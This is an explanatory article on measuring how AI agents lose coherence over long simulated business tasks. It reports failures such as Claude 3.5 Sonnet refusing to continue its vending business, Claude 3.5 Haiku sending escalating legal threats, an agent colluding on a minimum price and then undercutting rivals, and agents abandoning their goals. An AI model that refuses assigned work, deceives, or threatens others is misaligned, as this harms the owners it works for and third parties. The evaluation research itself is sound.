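# Measuring How AI Agents Lose Coherence over Days and Weeks

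## What it means for an AI agent to stay coherent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out a task through a series of actions. Agents write software, search the web, answer email and place orders, and developers now let some of them work for days without a person checking each step. On jobs that long, an agent may repeat work, contradict its earlier decisions or stop working altogether, even though each step is easy for it. Researchers call the ability to avoid these failures "long-term coherence", and since 2025 they have built tests to measure it.

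### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database. The model reads the task and writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next tool call, and so on until the job ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

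Suppose an agent that restocks a small shop finds on Monday that coffee is running low. It asks three suppliers for quotes, picks one, emails an order for 60 bags and waits. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes a similar agent that orders parts for a manufacturer and may wait two days for a manager to approve the price and three weeks for the goods. Meanwhile, the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer.

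Nothing in this loop changes the model. When it writes a tool call, its only information about the job is the text in its context window, which is the text it can read at one moment. The window has a maximum size, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). For Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 model, the maximum is 1 million tokens, and a job that lasts for weeks can exceed it. Problems can also start before the window is full, because models recall the contents of a long text less accurately than those of a short one. Anthropic calls this effect context rot.

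Developers have several ways to keep a long job inside the context window. The crudest is to cut off the oldest text. In most experiments with *Vending-Bench*, a test in which agents run a simulated vending machine, Backlund and Petersson (2025) showed the model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. A gentler method, compaction, replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* and OpenAI's *Compaction* both describe it as a service that developers can switch on. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compacts its history, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool results. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

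Any summary leaves things out, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is hard to predict which details later steps will need. Suppose the shop agent's summary keeps the supplier's address and the price of coffee but omits that 60 bags are on their way. A week later the shelf is still nearly empty, so the model reads the stock level and writes another order for 60 bags, as correct in every detail as the first. The agent has forgotten its first order in the sense that the order is no longer in the text the model reads.

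External memory is meant to prevent this. The agent uses tool calls to write and read notes, files or databases stored outside the context window. The files in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, persist between working sessions. But a note helps only if the agent reads it again. In Backlund and Petersson's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries covering sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of them.

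The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and control loop. The choice of scaffold has a large effect on results. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had eight models run a simulated online store for a year under two scaffolds, a minimal one and one with built-in planning, memory and code execution. Averaged over the models, the richer scaffold led to 53.3% higher final net assets, though one model, Kimi K2.6, did slightly worse with it. The right scaffold also varies by model. Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so they made the scaffold clear the window from time to time. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets unnecessary. A measurement of coherence therefore applies to a particular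 model in a particular scaffold, and it is risky to credit or blame the model alone.

### What coherence is, and what it is not

An agent is coherent if its actions over time fit its assigned goal, the facts and its own earlier actions. When the shop agent orders the same coffee twice, its second order doesn't fit its first. If it kept writing to a supplier that had announced it was closing, its actions wouldn't fit the facts.

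*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines coherence as keeping an agent's actions consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Shi and colleagues define it as preserving purposeful behaviour while adapting decisions to accumulating evidence, which makes it clearer that sticking to a plan is not enough. An agent that keeps ordering 60 bags of coffee a month after customers stop buying it is consistent, but it is ignoring the evidence. It could cancel the order because sales have collapsed and still be coherent. The survey's definition is hard to apply in practice because testers can't read a "representation" of the goal directly off a log of tool calls. The definition used here therefore refers to actions, which testers can observe.

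Coherence is also different from the size of a model's context window and the quality of its memory. Chen and colleagues complain that the literature mixes up how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next. These can vary independently. For example, an agent with good summaries can get through a very long task with a short window, and a model with a huge window may still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

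Coherence also differs from capability, which is whether the agent can do a given step at all. Both of the shop agent's coffee orders would pass any test of order writing, and the fault appears only when someone reads them together. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers some experimental support for the distinction. It gives models the knowledge and the plan that a long task requires, so that they only have to carry out the plan. It attributes failures on simple tasks that have been made longer to mistakes in execution rather than an inability to reason.

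A failed long run does not prove that an agent lost coherence, because the chance of at least one ordinary mistake grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or about 693 steps at 99.9%. Such an agent will fail most long jobs without getting any worse. A single mistake usually doesn't ruin a real job, because the agent can notice and correct it, so the outcome depends heavily on what the agent does after a mistake.

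The failures Backlund and Petersson report show how the two kinds of fault can occur together. They typically began when an agent misread an email giving the expected delivery date for an order. On the morning of that date, the agent acted as if the goods had arrived, though they might come later in the day, and its attempt to restock the machine failed. A short test could catch that misreading, and a person would have recovered by checking again later. The agents instead went off on long tangents to solve a problem that did not exist, and the tangents, rather than the misreading, count as a loss of coherence.

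Alignment concerns whether an agent's aims and methods are acceptable, and a coherent agent's may not be. An agent that sold spoiled food for a year and systematically hid the complaints would be highly coherent. Backlund and Petersson note that the skills their own test measures, such as acquiring capital and managing resources, are useful for a business agent but are also needed in many hypothetical scenarios where AI does serious harm. An agent with harmless aims can also be incoherent and bankrupt a shop by buying coffee every week. Incoherence and misalignment are harder to tell apart when an agent begins to break its owner's rules late in a run. If the shop agent starts overcharging customers in its third month, the tester has to find out whether the pricing rule had dropped out of its context window or was there all along.

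### Three ways of losing coherence

A breakdown is an abrupt loss of coherence, in which the agent loops, contradicts itself or abandons the task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this a meltdown, and describes it as a transition from behaviour that is coherent but incorrect to looping, self-contradiction and made-up tool results. So an agent may be wrong for a long time before it breaks down. For example, a shop agent that buys too much coffee every month because of a bad sales forecast is mistaken but still coherent. In one of Backlund and Petersson's runs, OpenAI's o3-mini broke down when it stopped writing tool calls in the required format and instead wrote that it was moving on to the next day, which left the software with nothing to execute. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

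Drift is slower. The agent stays busy and has some reason for each action, but its behaviour moves away from the assigned goal or rules. The shop agent might go from comparing coffee prices to researching coffee growers and, some weeks later, to drafting a newsletter about coffee while the shelves are empty. In a similar case, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not stocking its vending machine properly, blamed the poor sales on the location, and began looking into permits and setting up meetings with vendors about a new site.

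Activity decay is a gradual decline in how often the agent acts or follows up on what it started. The shop agent checks its stock every day in the first month and every few days in the second, and in the third it leaves supplier emails unanswered. Backlund and Petersson found that average tool use declined over time for all their main models. For the best two, they attributed the decline mostly to runs ending, which left fewer agents to include in the count on later days. Behavior within single runs is better evidence. For long stretches, o3-mini did little except wait for the next day, and its net worth fell.

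However, an agent can become less active without failing. In MerchantBench, the agents could act twice per simulated day. During its quietest 30 days, Kimi K2.6 in the minimal scaffold used only 10.6% of these chances, while the human participants used all of theirs. But Qwen3.7-Max in the richer scaffold used only 22.2% in its quietest 30 days, and it ended the year with more money than any other AI setup. An agent with enough stock doesn't need to order more, so a tester has to show that the agent left work undone before calling a fall in activity a loss of coherence.

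### Why short tests miss it

A test that lasts a few minutes ends once the shop agent has placed its first order, before the goods arrive or the agent needs to order again. That first order is still in the context window. Drift and activity decay are changes over time, so a tester can only see them by comparing late behaviour with early behaviour. A breakdown can happen at any moment, but a short run gives it few chances to occur. In Backlund and Petersson's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its 30,000-token window after 51 simulated days on average, and kept selling until day 102. A test of one simulated week would usually have ended long before either point. Simulation makes such long tests practical, since most runs took only five to ten hours of real time.

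Interest in these tests comes partly from a 2024 interview with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, published as *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that models were already clever from moment to moment but could work coherently for only about five minutes, and asked what problems would remain once training had fixed that. Schulman answered that some improvement on long tasks "might go quite far". But he also said that the models had "various weaknesses besides long-term coherence", and he did not expect a little more coherence to be enough for human-level AI. Backlund and Petersson later credited him with the idea that long-term coherence was the missing piece, a rather stronger claim than he made.

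Backlund and Petersson proposed testing coherence with tasks that are simple but long. Earlier work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that models gained much less than people did from extra time, but it had used very complex research tasks, where a failure might mean only that the work was too hard. If an agent can order drinks and set a price on the first day but can no longer keep the business going on the hundredth, the difficulty of the steps is unlikely to explain the failure.

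Agents have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model from November 2026 that can run loosely defined engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of other agents. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Agents still struggled to run a business for a long time in July 2026, when the best AI setup in Shi and colleagues' simulated store finished the year with 27.3% of the net assets of people who had never run an online shop before.

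## Deciding what counts as a serious failure and what to count time in

To measure how long an agent stays coherent, a tester has to date each failure, which requires a precise definition of failure. Suppose two people read the log of a shop agent that ended the month with an empty shelf. One dates the failure to the day the agent forgot an order, and the other to the day, two weeks later, when customers found nothing to buy. Their estimates of the time to failure then differ by two weeks. Testers usually address this by writing a codebook, a set of rules for labeling logs, before the runs begin.

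### A codebook for the shop agent

Most mistakes should not count as serious failures. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, more than seven per run. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors other than the one in each run that caused the failure. A tester who measured the time to the first error would therefore mostly be timing errors that did no harm. For this reason, the levels below are based on an error's lasting effects.

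| Level | Rule | Signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An action conflicts with the instructions, the facts or the agent's earlier actions, but does not reach the next level | A call to a tool that does not exist; a repeat of a call that has just failed; a wrong price that the agent corrects before any sale |
| Major | The conflict costs the shop more than $200, or breaks one of the owner's rules in dealings with a customer or supplier | Two payments for one order; a sale above the price limit |
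| Total | For seven days in a row the agent does nothing useful for its goal, although work is waiting | Only "wait" calls; text without tool calls; emails on other subjects while the shelf is empty |

A serious failure is any major or total failure. The $200 and seven-day thresholds are arbitrary, but the tester has to fix them in advance, because thresholds chosen afterwards can make almost any agent look good. Several of the minor signs come from *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail.

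The codebook also needs a rule for telling an incoherent decision from one that is merely bad. Qi and colleagues' automatic error detector accepts an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and whatever that statement contradicts. Human coders can apply the same test by requiring themselves to point to the action and to an earlier line it conflicts with. If there is no such line, the decision was coherent, however badly it turned out. If the agent gave a reason based on new information, the conflict counts as a change of plan, not as incoherence. The earlier line counts even if it had dropped out of the context window, because why the agent missed it is a separate question. When the agent fails to act, the coder points to the duty and to the moment its deadline passed.

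The onset is the date of the action that created the conflict, or of the missed deadline. It can come well before the damage is visible. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, had ten graduate researchers find the root cause of 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. The paper defines the root cause as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task was still solvable. Mistakes in perceiving the screen, planning or deciding when to stop had no visible effect for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them became visible only at the last step. Coders should therefore record the date the damage became visible separately from the onset.

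Here is an invented log to try the rules on.

| Line | Day | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Owner's instructions: keep coffee on the shelf, answer suppliers within two days, never charge more than $15 a bag |
| 2 | 2 | Agent forecasts a holiday rush and orders 200 bags at $8 |
| 3 | 12 | Holiday over, 150 bags unsold; agent cuts the price to $10 |
| 4 | 20 | Agent sets the price to $18 |
| 5 | 20 | Agent rereads the instructions and sets the price to $14; no sales in between |
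| 6 | 31 | Stock low; agent orders 60 bags at $8, and the supplier confirms delivery for day 38 |
| 7 | 33 | Stock low; agent orders 60 bags at $8 from the same supplier |
| 8 | 38 | 120 bags reach the storeroom; agent accuses the supplier of a mistake |
| 9 | 40 | Supplier sends copies of both orders and offers to take back 60 bags |
| 10 | 41–60 | Agent calls "wait for next day" 20 times; the shelf is empty from day 44, the storeroom full |

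Line 2 is the most expensive decision in the log, but it is a bad forecast rather than a loss of coherence, because it conflicts with nothing before it and the agent responds sensibly to the evidence in line 3. Line 4 conflicts with line 1, but the agent corrects it before anyone pays $18, so it is minor. Line 7 conflicts with line 6, and the agent gives no reason for ordering again. The duplicate order costs $480, so this failure is major. Its onset is day 33, and the damage is visible on day 38. It would have been minor if the agent had accepted the supplier's offer on day 40 and got its money back. Line 10 is total, and its onset is day 42, when the deadline for answering the supplier passed.

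The first serious failure therefore falls on day 33. Without the codebook, a reader could defend day 2, 20, 33, 38 or 42. Drift will still be hard to date, because there may be no single line where it starts. Coders can date it to the first day of the first seven-day stretch that meets the rule for a total failure.

### How well people and models agree on the labels

Two coders can often agree by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marking errors in agents' runs agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but κ was only 0.47. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 75%, presumably because most of the answers were "no error".

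Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tested such labels on a large collection of runs. For their benchmark, HORIZON, they collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, of which 1,995 failed. They sort the failures into seven categories:

- environment: something outside the agent changes or breaks, or the agent doesn't notice a change
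- instruction: the instruction is unclear, or the agent only partly understands it
- false assumption: the agent treats a guess as a fact
- planning error: the agent picks the wrong steps or the wrong order
- catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context window
- memory limitation: the information the agent needs has dropped out of the window
- history error accumulation: later steps build on an early mistake

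Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs and agreed at κ = 0.61. A language model judge then agreed with one human annotator at κ = 0.84, also on 40 runs, and Wang and colleagues used it to label the rest. The second score looks better than it is because 40 runs are 2% of the failures, and because a judge that agrees with one person more closely than two experts agree with each other may be copying how that person settles unclear cases.

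The categories also serve a different purpose from the codebook's. They describe why a task failed, but not how bad the failure was or when it began. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures, and many of these could be bad but coherent decisions. A robot dropping a block because its gripper slips at random also counts as a failure, so HORIZON's failure rates don't measure how often agents lose coherence.

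Identifying when a failure happened gets harder as runs get longer. Qi and colleagues' three annotators agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps (multi-rater κ = 0.91), but less well in programming runs averaging 120 steps (0.67), though the difference in subject may explain part of the gap. Models did much worse. The best one that simply read the log and named a step was right 52.5% of the time on the shorter runs and 17.4% on the longer ones. Having models vote helps only sometimes. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models looked for the root cause of 1,496 failed runs but reached no majority on 384, so people had to decide those.

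All of these studies compare one opinion with another. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked the labels against the agent's behaviour. They took 47 failed runs of a programming agent, restored the computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates *V*(*h*ₜ), the agent's chance of success given its history *h*ₜ up to step *t*. If a step caused the failure, *V* should drop there. Of 188 answers from four OpenAI models acting as judges, only 7 named the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same written rules, flagged at most one of those ten, but the two gave the same answer on only 15 of 30 failed runs.

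In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, so no single step caused the failure. Shen and colleagues conclude that the point of no return is a more stable way to date a failure. They define it as the first step after which the chance of success stays below a small threshold (15% in their study). But finding it took about 331 continuations per failed run, which would require a great deal of compute for a simulated business that runs for hours.

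An easier solution is to allow some tolerance. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges identified the round in which information was first shared. Their answers matched exactly in 87% of cases and were within one round of each other in 95%. For the shop, a tester might count two onset dates as matching if they are no more than a day apart, and report the agreement rate both with and without this tolerance.

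### Signs a program can check

A program can detect some signs of failure without a judge. It can record when sales stop, check whether each message contains a valid tool call, or measure how unpredictable the agent's recent actions are (their entropy). It gives the same failure date every time it is run on the same log. A model judge is also reliable on facts this simple. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use a phone, the judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but it was wrong on 13 to 16% of questions about meaning, such as whether a summary was correct.

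Programs don't detect whether an agent's actions make sense. In one of Backlund and Petersson's runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day and shortened the deadline from 30 days to one second. A check for invalid tool calls would not flag those emails. Sales are also a poor measure of when a failure began, because a well-stocked vending machine keeps selling after its operator has stopped making sense. Using the date of the last sale can also miss a long failure in the middle of a run. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead at message 245, then realized about 800 messages later that its goods had arrived and went back to selling.

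Judges can catch the threats and the false obituary, but they are slower, disagree with each other and, as Shen and colleagues found, see mistakes in runs that went well. It makes sense to have a program mark suspicious stretches and then have two coders, who don't know how the run ended, apply the codebook to them. The coders should also read a random sample of the unmarked stretches to find out what the program misses.

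### Five clocks

Recording when a failure happened also requires a unit. The length of a run in the original Vending-Bench can be measured in at least five units, which give very different impressions of how long it is.

| Clock | Original Vending-Bench | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Up to 2,000 messages | A glance at the bank balance counts as much as a large order |
| Tokens | About 25 million in most runs | Depends on how much history the scaffold sends with each call |
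| Simulated days | Up to 222 | Stands still when the agent does not act |
| Wall-clock time | 5 to 10 hours in most runs | Depends on the speed of the computers |
| Human task time | 5 hours for 67 simulated days (one person) | Measures the work, not the agent's running time |

Months of simulated business passed in less than half a real day. At the human player's pace, 222 simulated days would take about 17 hours. So an agent that keeps such a business going for seven simulated months has not shown that it can run unattended for that long in real time.

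Different measures of time don't convert at a fixed rate, even within one test. In Vending-Bench, each tool call moved simulated time forward by between five minutes and five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next day. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet run used 1,076 messages to cover about 18 days, or about 60 messages a day. The longest o3-mini run covered 222 days within the 2,000-message limit, or about nine messages a day. If an agent working at the first rate failed on day 20 and one working at the second rate failed on day 100, the second would have lasted five times as many days but failed after fewer messages, 900 compared with 1,200.

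Simulated time can stop during a breakdown, because only tool use advances it. The roughly 1,300 messages in which o3-mini wrote no valid tool call should therefore have taken up no simulated time, and a chart of simulated days would leave out the worst part of that run.

Counting steps has a different problem. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can take 50 actions on a short task because it keeps failing at something simple. They instead count the fewest useful actions needed to complete the task, such as eight to find and buy a pair of headphones. This count describes the task well, but it can't be used to mark when a failure happened during a run.

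Human task time is the unit most often mistaken for running time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR doesn't report their exact times because these vary greatly with the provider and the setup. A tester also can't create a long task by adding up short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A simulated shop falls between one long task and many short ones, because much of the work repeats but yesterday's orders affect what the agent should do today.

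The safest approach is to log all five clocks and choose the main one before the test. Simulated days work well for questions about the business, and steps for breakdowns in which the agent stops acting.

### What a simulated day leaves out

In many tests, the environment pauses while the agent thinks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists nine benchmarks for agents that use a screen, including the widely used OSWorld and WebArena, in which the agent looks, acts and looks again in strict turns. In a real shop, a supplier can withdraw an offer while the model is still writing its reply. Newer simulators partly reproduce this. In *ARE* (2025), the clock runs while the agent thinks, though it pauses between turns. *Gaia2* (2026), which runs on the same platform, adds scheduled interruptions, such as a message from a friend one minute after the start. *CoworkerBench* (2026) simulates a day at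 an office and counts the time the agent spends thinking, but it cannot represent a live meeting, a process running alongside the agent, or colleagues who talk among themselves.

Real software also changes while the agent is using it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that is reorganising files when a cloud-storage program renames the folders. The agent mistakes the resulting errors for temporary faults and keeps working from the old folder structure. Testers often remove such changes so that they can replay a run exactly. Hu and colleagues switched off automatic updates and notifications for this reason. Shen and colleagues cut their agents off from the network, but could still reproduce only 70 of 94 runs.

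Other people are the hardest part to simulate. In the original Vending-Bench, a language model wrote the suppliers' replies, which arrived at the start of the next day. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the later version adds suppliers who work against the agent, along with other real-world complications. In discussing the limits of its measure, METR (2026) notes that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

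These omissions could make the failure rate per simulated day too low or too high for a real shop. A real supplier might confuse the agent by changing a delivery date, but might also prevent a mistake by phoning to ask whether the shop really wants the same 60 bags twice. Only records from real shops can show whether the simulated rate is too low or too high.

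## Choosing a simulated business to test in

A tester needs many runs of the same job to measure when an agent fails, and repeated bankruptcies in a real business would cost too much. Researchers have therefore built simulated businesses that run for months or years of simulated time. These simulations differ in how long a mistake keeps hurting the business and in which results raise the final score, so the choice of simulation affects what a tester can learn.

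### The original Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench (February 2025), Backlund and Petersson gave an agent $500 and a twelve-slot vending machine with a $2 daily fee. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model did five runs.

To stock the machine, the agent uses a search engine to find popular products and the email addresses of nearby wholesalers. It emails the wholesalers and the next day receives replies that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote using real information about each company. An order must name the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and the agent receives an email confirming their arrival. The agent can't handle the machine directly, so it sends instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human worker and can stock the machine, set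 prices and collect the cash.

The simulator calculates sales once a day. GPT-4o generates three numbers for each product: its base sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. For a drink with base sales of ten cans a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, charging $2.20 (10% above the reference price) cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The simulator then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, adds random noise and rounds the result. The agent has to infer all of this from its sales. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the one human player never discovered.

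The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (still selling) |
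| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 |

All of the models in the table are now obsolete, and Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, lists the original test as deprecated. The table is still useful for learning to read such scores, because the means leave out most of what happened. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a mean above the $500 it started with, but four of its five runs failed within days without selling anything, and a single good run pulled up the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than o3-mini on average, but o3-mini increased its net worth in four runs out of five, while Sonnet did so in only three.

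The human row comes from one person with no knowledge of the task, who played for five hours. The machine was still selling when the session ended, so 67 days is a minimum for how long the person could have kept it selling. Afterwards the player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried, which is plausible, but one run can't confirm it.

### How a wrong date became a breakdown

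Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, shows how the usual first error, misreading a delivery date, could grow into a breakdown. The agent told the worker to stock goods that had not arrived and got error messages. Waiting for the goods would have solved the problem. But the agent mistakenly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, rather than after ten days of unpaid fees, so waiting seemed likely to make it fail.

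By message 190 the agent was searching for emergency contacts at a support team that did not exist. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing. The $2 fee kept leaving its account, and at message 359 it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. At message 391 it refused to continue, and when the software sent later reminders, it insisted that the business no longer existed. The run ended at message 1,076. By the agent's own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for nearly eight months.

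Under the codebook above, the misread date is only a minor error, and the serious failure lies in the days that followed.

Besides testing different memory sizes, Backlund and Petersson varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. At $0, sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. A high fee will therefore lead to many bankruptcies and few late failures, because few agents will stay in business long enough to fail late.

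### Vending-Bench 2 and Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500, the $2 fee and the supplier emails, but lasts a simulated year. The company added problems it had met while running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and deliver another, and even honest ones expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

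The score is also simpler, since only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, and the agent's instructions include this rule. Unsold stock is worth nothing, so a sensible agent stops ordering in the last weeks. A tester who counts orders per week could mistake this drop for activity decay.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with $15,515. Two months later it had lost first place to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table gives some of the scores, including three from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each is an average of five or six runs.

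| Model | Mean final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 (12th place) | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | September 2026 |
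| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |

No model is close to the game's limit. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best score. That estimate is based on a calculation, not on a person's result in the game.

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and to get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. In 2025, by contrast, the models that Backlund and Petersson tested all became less active over time. If none of the best models now deteriorates during the year, the test may no longer distinguish them by their coherence, and the differences between their scores probably come from skills such as bargaining.

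In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and undercut each other's prices. Each agent is still scored separately. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, with an average balance of $10,530. The other two averaged $8,094 and $7,930.

Arena is useful for finding misconduct but awkward for measuring coherence, because an agent's balance depends on who its rivals are. Some actions in Arena are also hard to label. In a game that Vending Times described in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Contradicting its own earlier action normally suggests incoherence, but the agent could equally have been tricking its rivals deliberately, in consistent pursuit of its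 goal. Coders would need to read the agent's reasoning to decide.

### MerchantBench

MerchantBench (Shi and colleagues, July 2026) simulates a different kind of business, an online shop that holds no stock. When a customer orders an item, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier, who ships it. The agent pays the supplier at once but receives the customer's payment only after delivery and a further wait of up to a week. An agent that sells too much too quickly can therefore run out of cash even if every sale is profitable.

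The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, which covers fines it can't otherwise pay. If the deposit runs out, the shop closes. The agent can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843. The products are real and come from the Chinese wholesale site 1688, along with a year of their actual daily demand. The simulated year includes the big shopping festivals and the slump around the Spring Festival, so a good choice of products in June is often a poor one in January.

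For each product, the simulator calculates the expected number of orders per hour:

λ = *D* · *w* · *r* · *ℓ* · (*p* / *p*_ref)^(−ε)

Here *D* is the product's real demand on that day, *w* is the share of it that falls in that hour, and the last term lowers demand when the agent's price *p* rises above the reference price. The simulator draws the actual number of orders from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.

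The factors *r* and *ℓ* depend on what the agent did earlier. The factor *r* is based on the shop's star rating and ranges from 0.10 for the worst shops to 1.20 for the best. Bad reviews, refunds and late deliveries all lower the rating, and the weight of any one outcome takes 30 days to fall by half. The factor *ℓ* is the product's visibility in the shop. It rises for two weeks after the agent lists the product and then declines, and under the formula's published settings it drops to half its peak about 102 days after listing. A neglected shop therefore slowly loses customers.

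The agent sees some feedback immediately, such as a supplier raising a price or withdrawing a product. Other feedback is delayed. When a customer places an order, the simulator determines whether they will cancel, ask for a refund, leave a bad review or be satisfied, but the agent doesn't find out until it happens. An agent that lists a shoddy product therefore sees good sales first and complaints days later. To respond well, it has to connect the complaints to its earlier decision to list the product.

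Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds, three times each, for 48 runs in total. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the richer scaffold, finished with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people who had never run an online shop averaged 217,610 yuan, using a dashboard made for humans and spreading the simulated year over five calendar days. Three people is a small sample, but a few more participants would be unlikely to close a gap this large.

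The logs contain clear examples of lost coherence. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and it took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act, although it still had useful things to do. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 theorized that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This was false because each product in the simulator attracts its own demand, but the agent saved the theory in its notes and kept acting on it. Its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max wrote down day 285 as the end of the simulation. It stopped filling empty slots three days before that date, with 83 days left, and corrected the error only after day 285 had passed.

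Shi and colleagues distinguish operational coherence, which means continuing to tend the shop and follow up on earlier decisions, from strategic coherence, which means making decisions that still serve the goal and respond to the evidence. They treat all three of these cases as failures of strategic coherence, and add that a decline in activity often starts with such a failure. Kimi K2.6, for example, mostly stopped tending its shop after it gave up on the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 kept making decisions for most of the year, and counting its tool calls alone would not have revealed what was wrong with those decisions.

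### Startups and a supermarket

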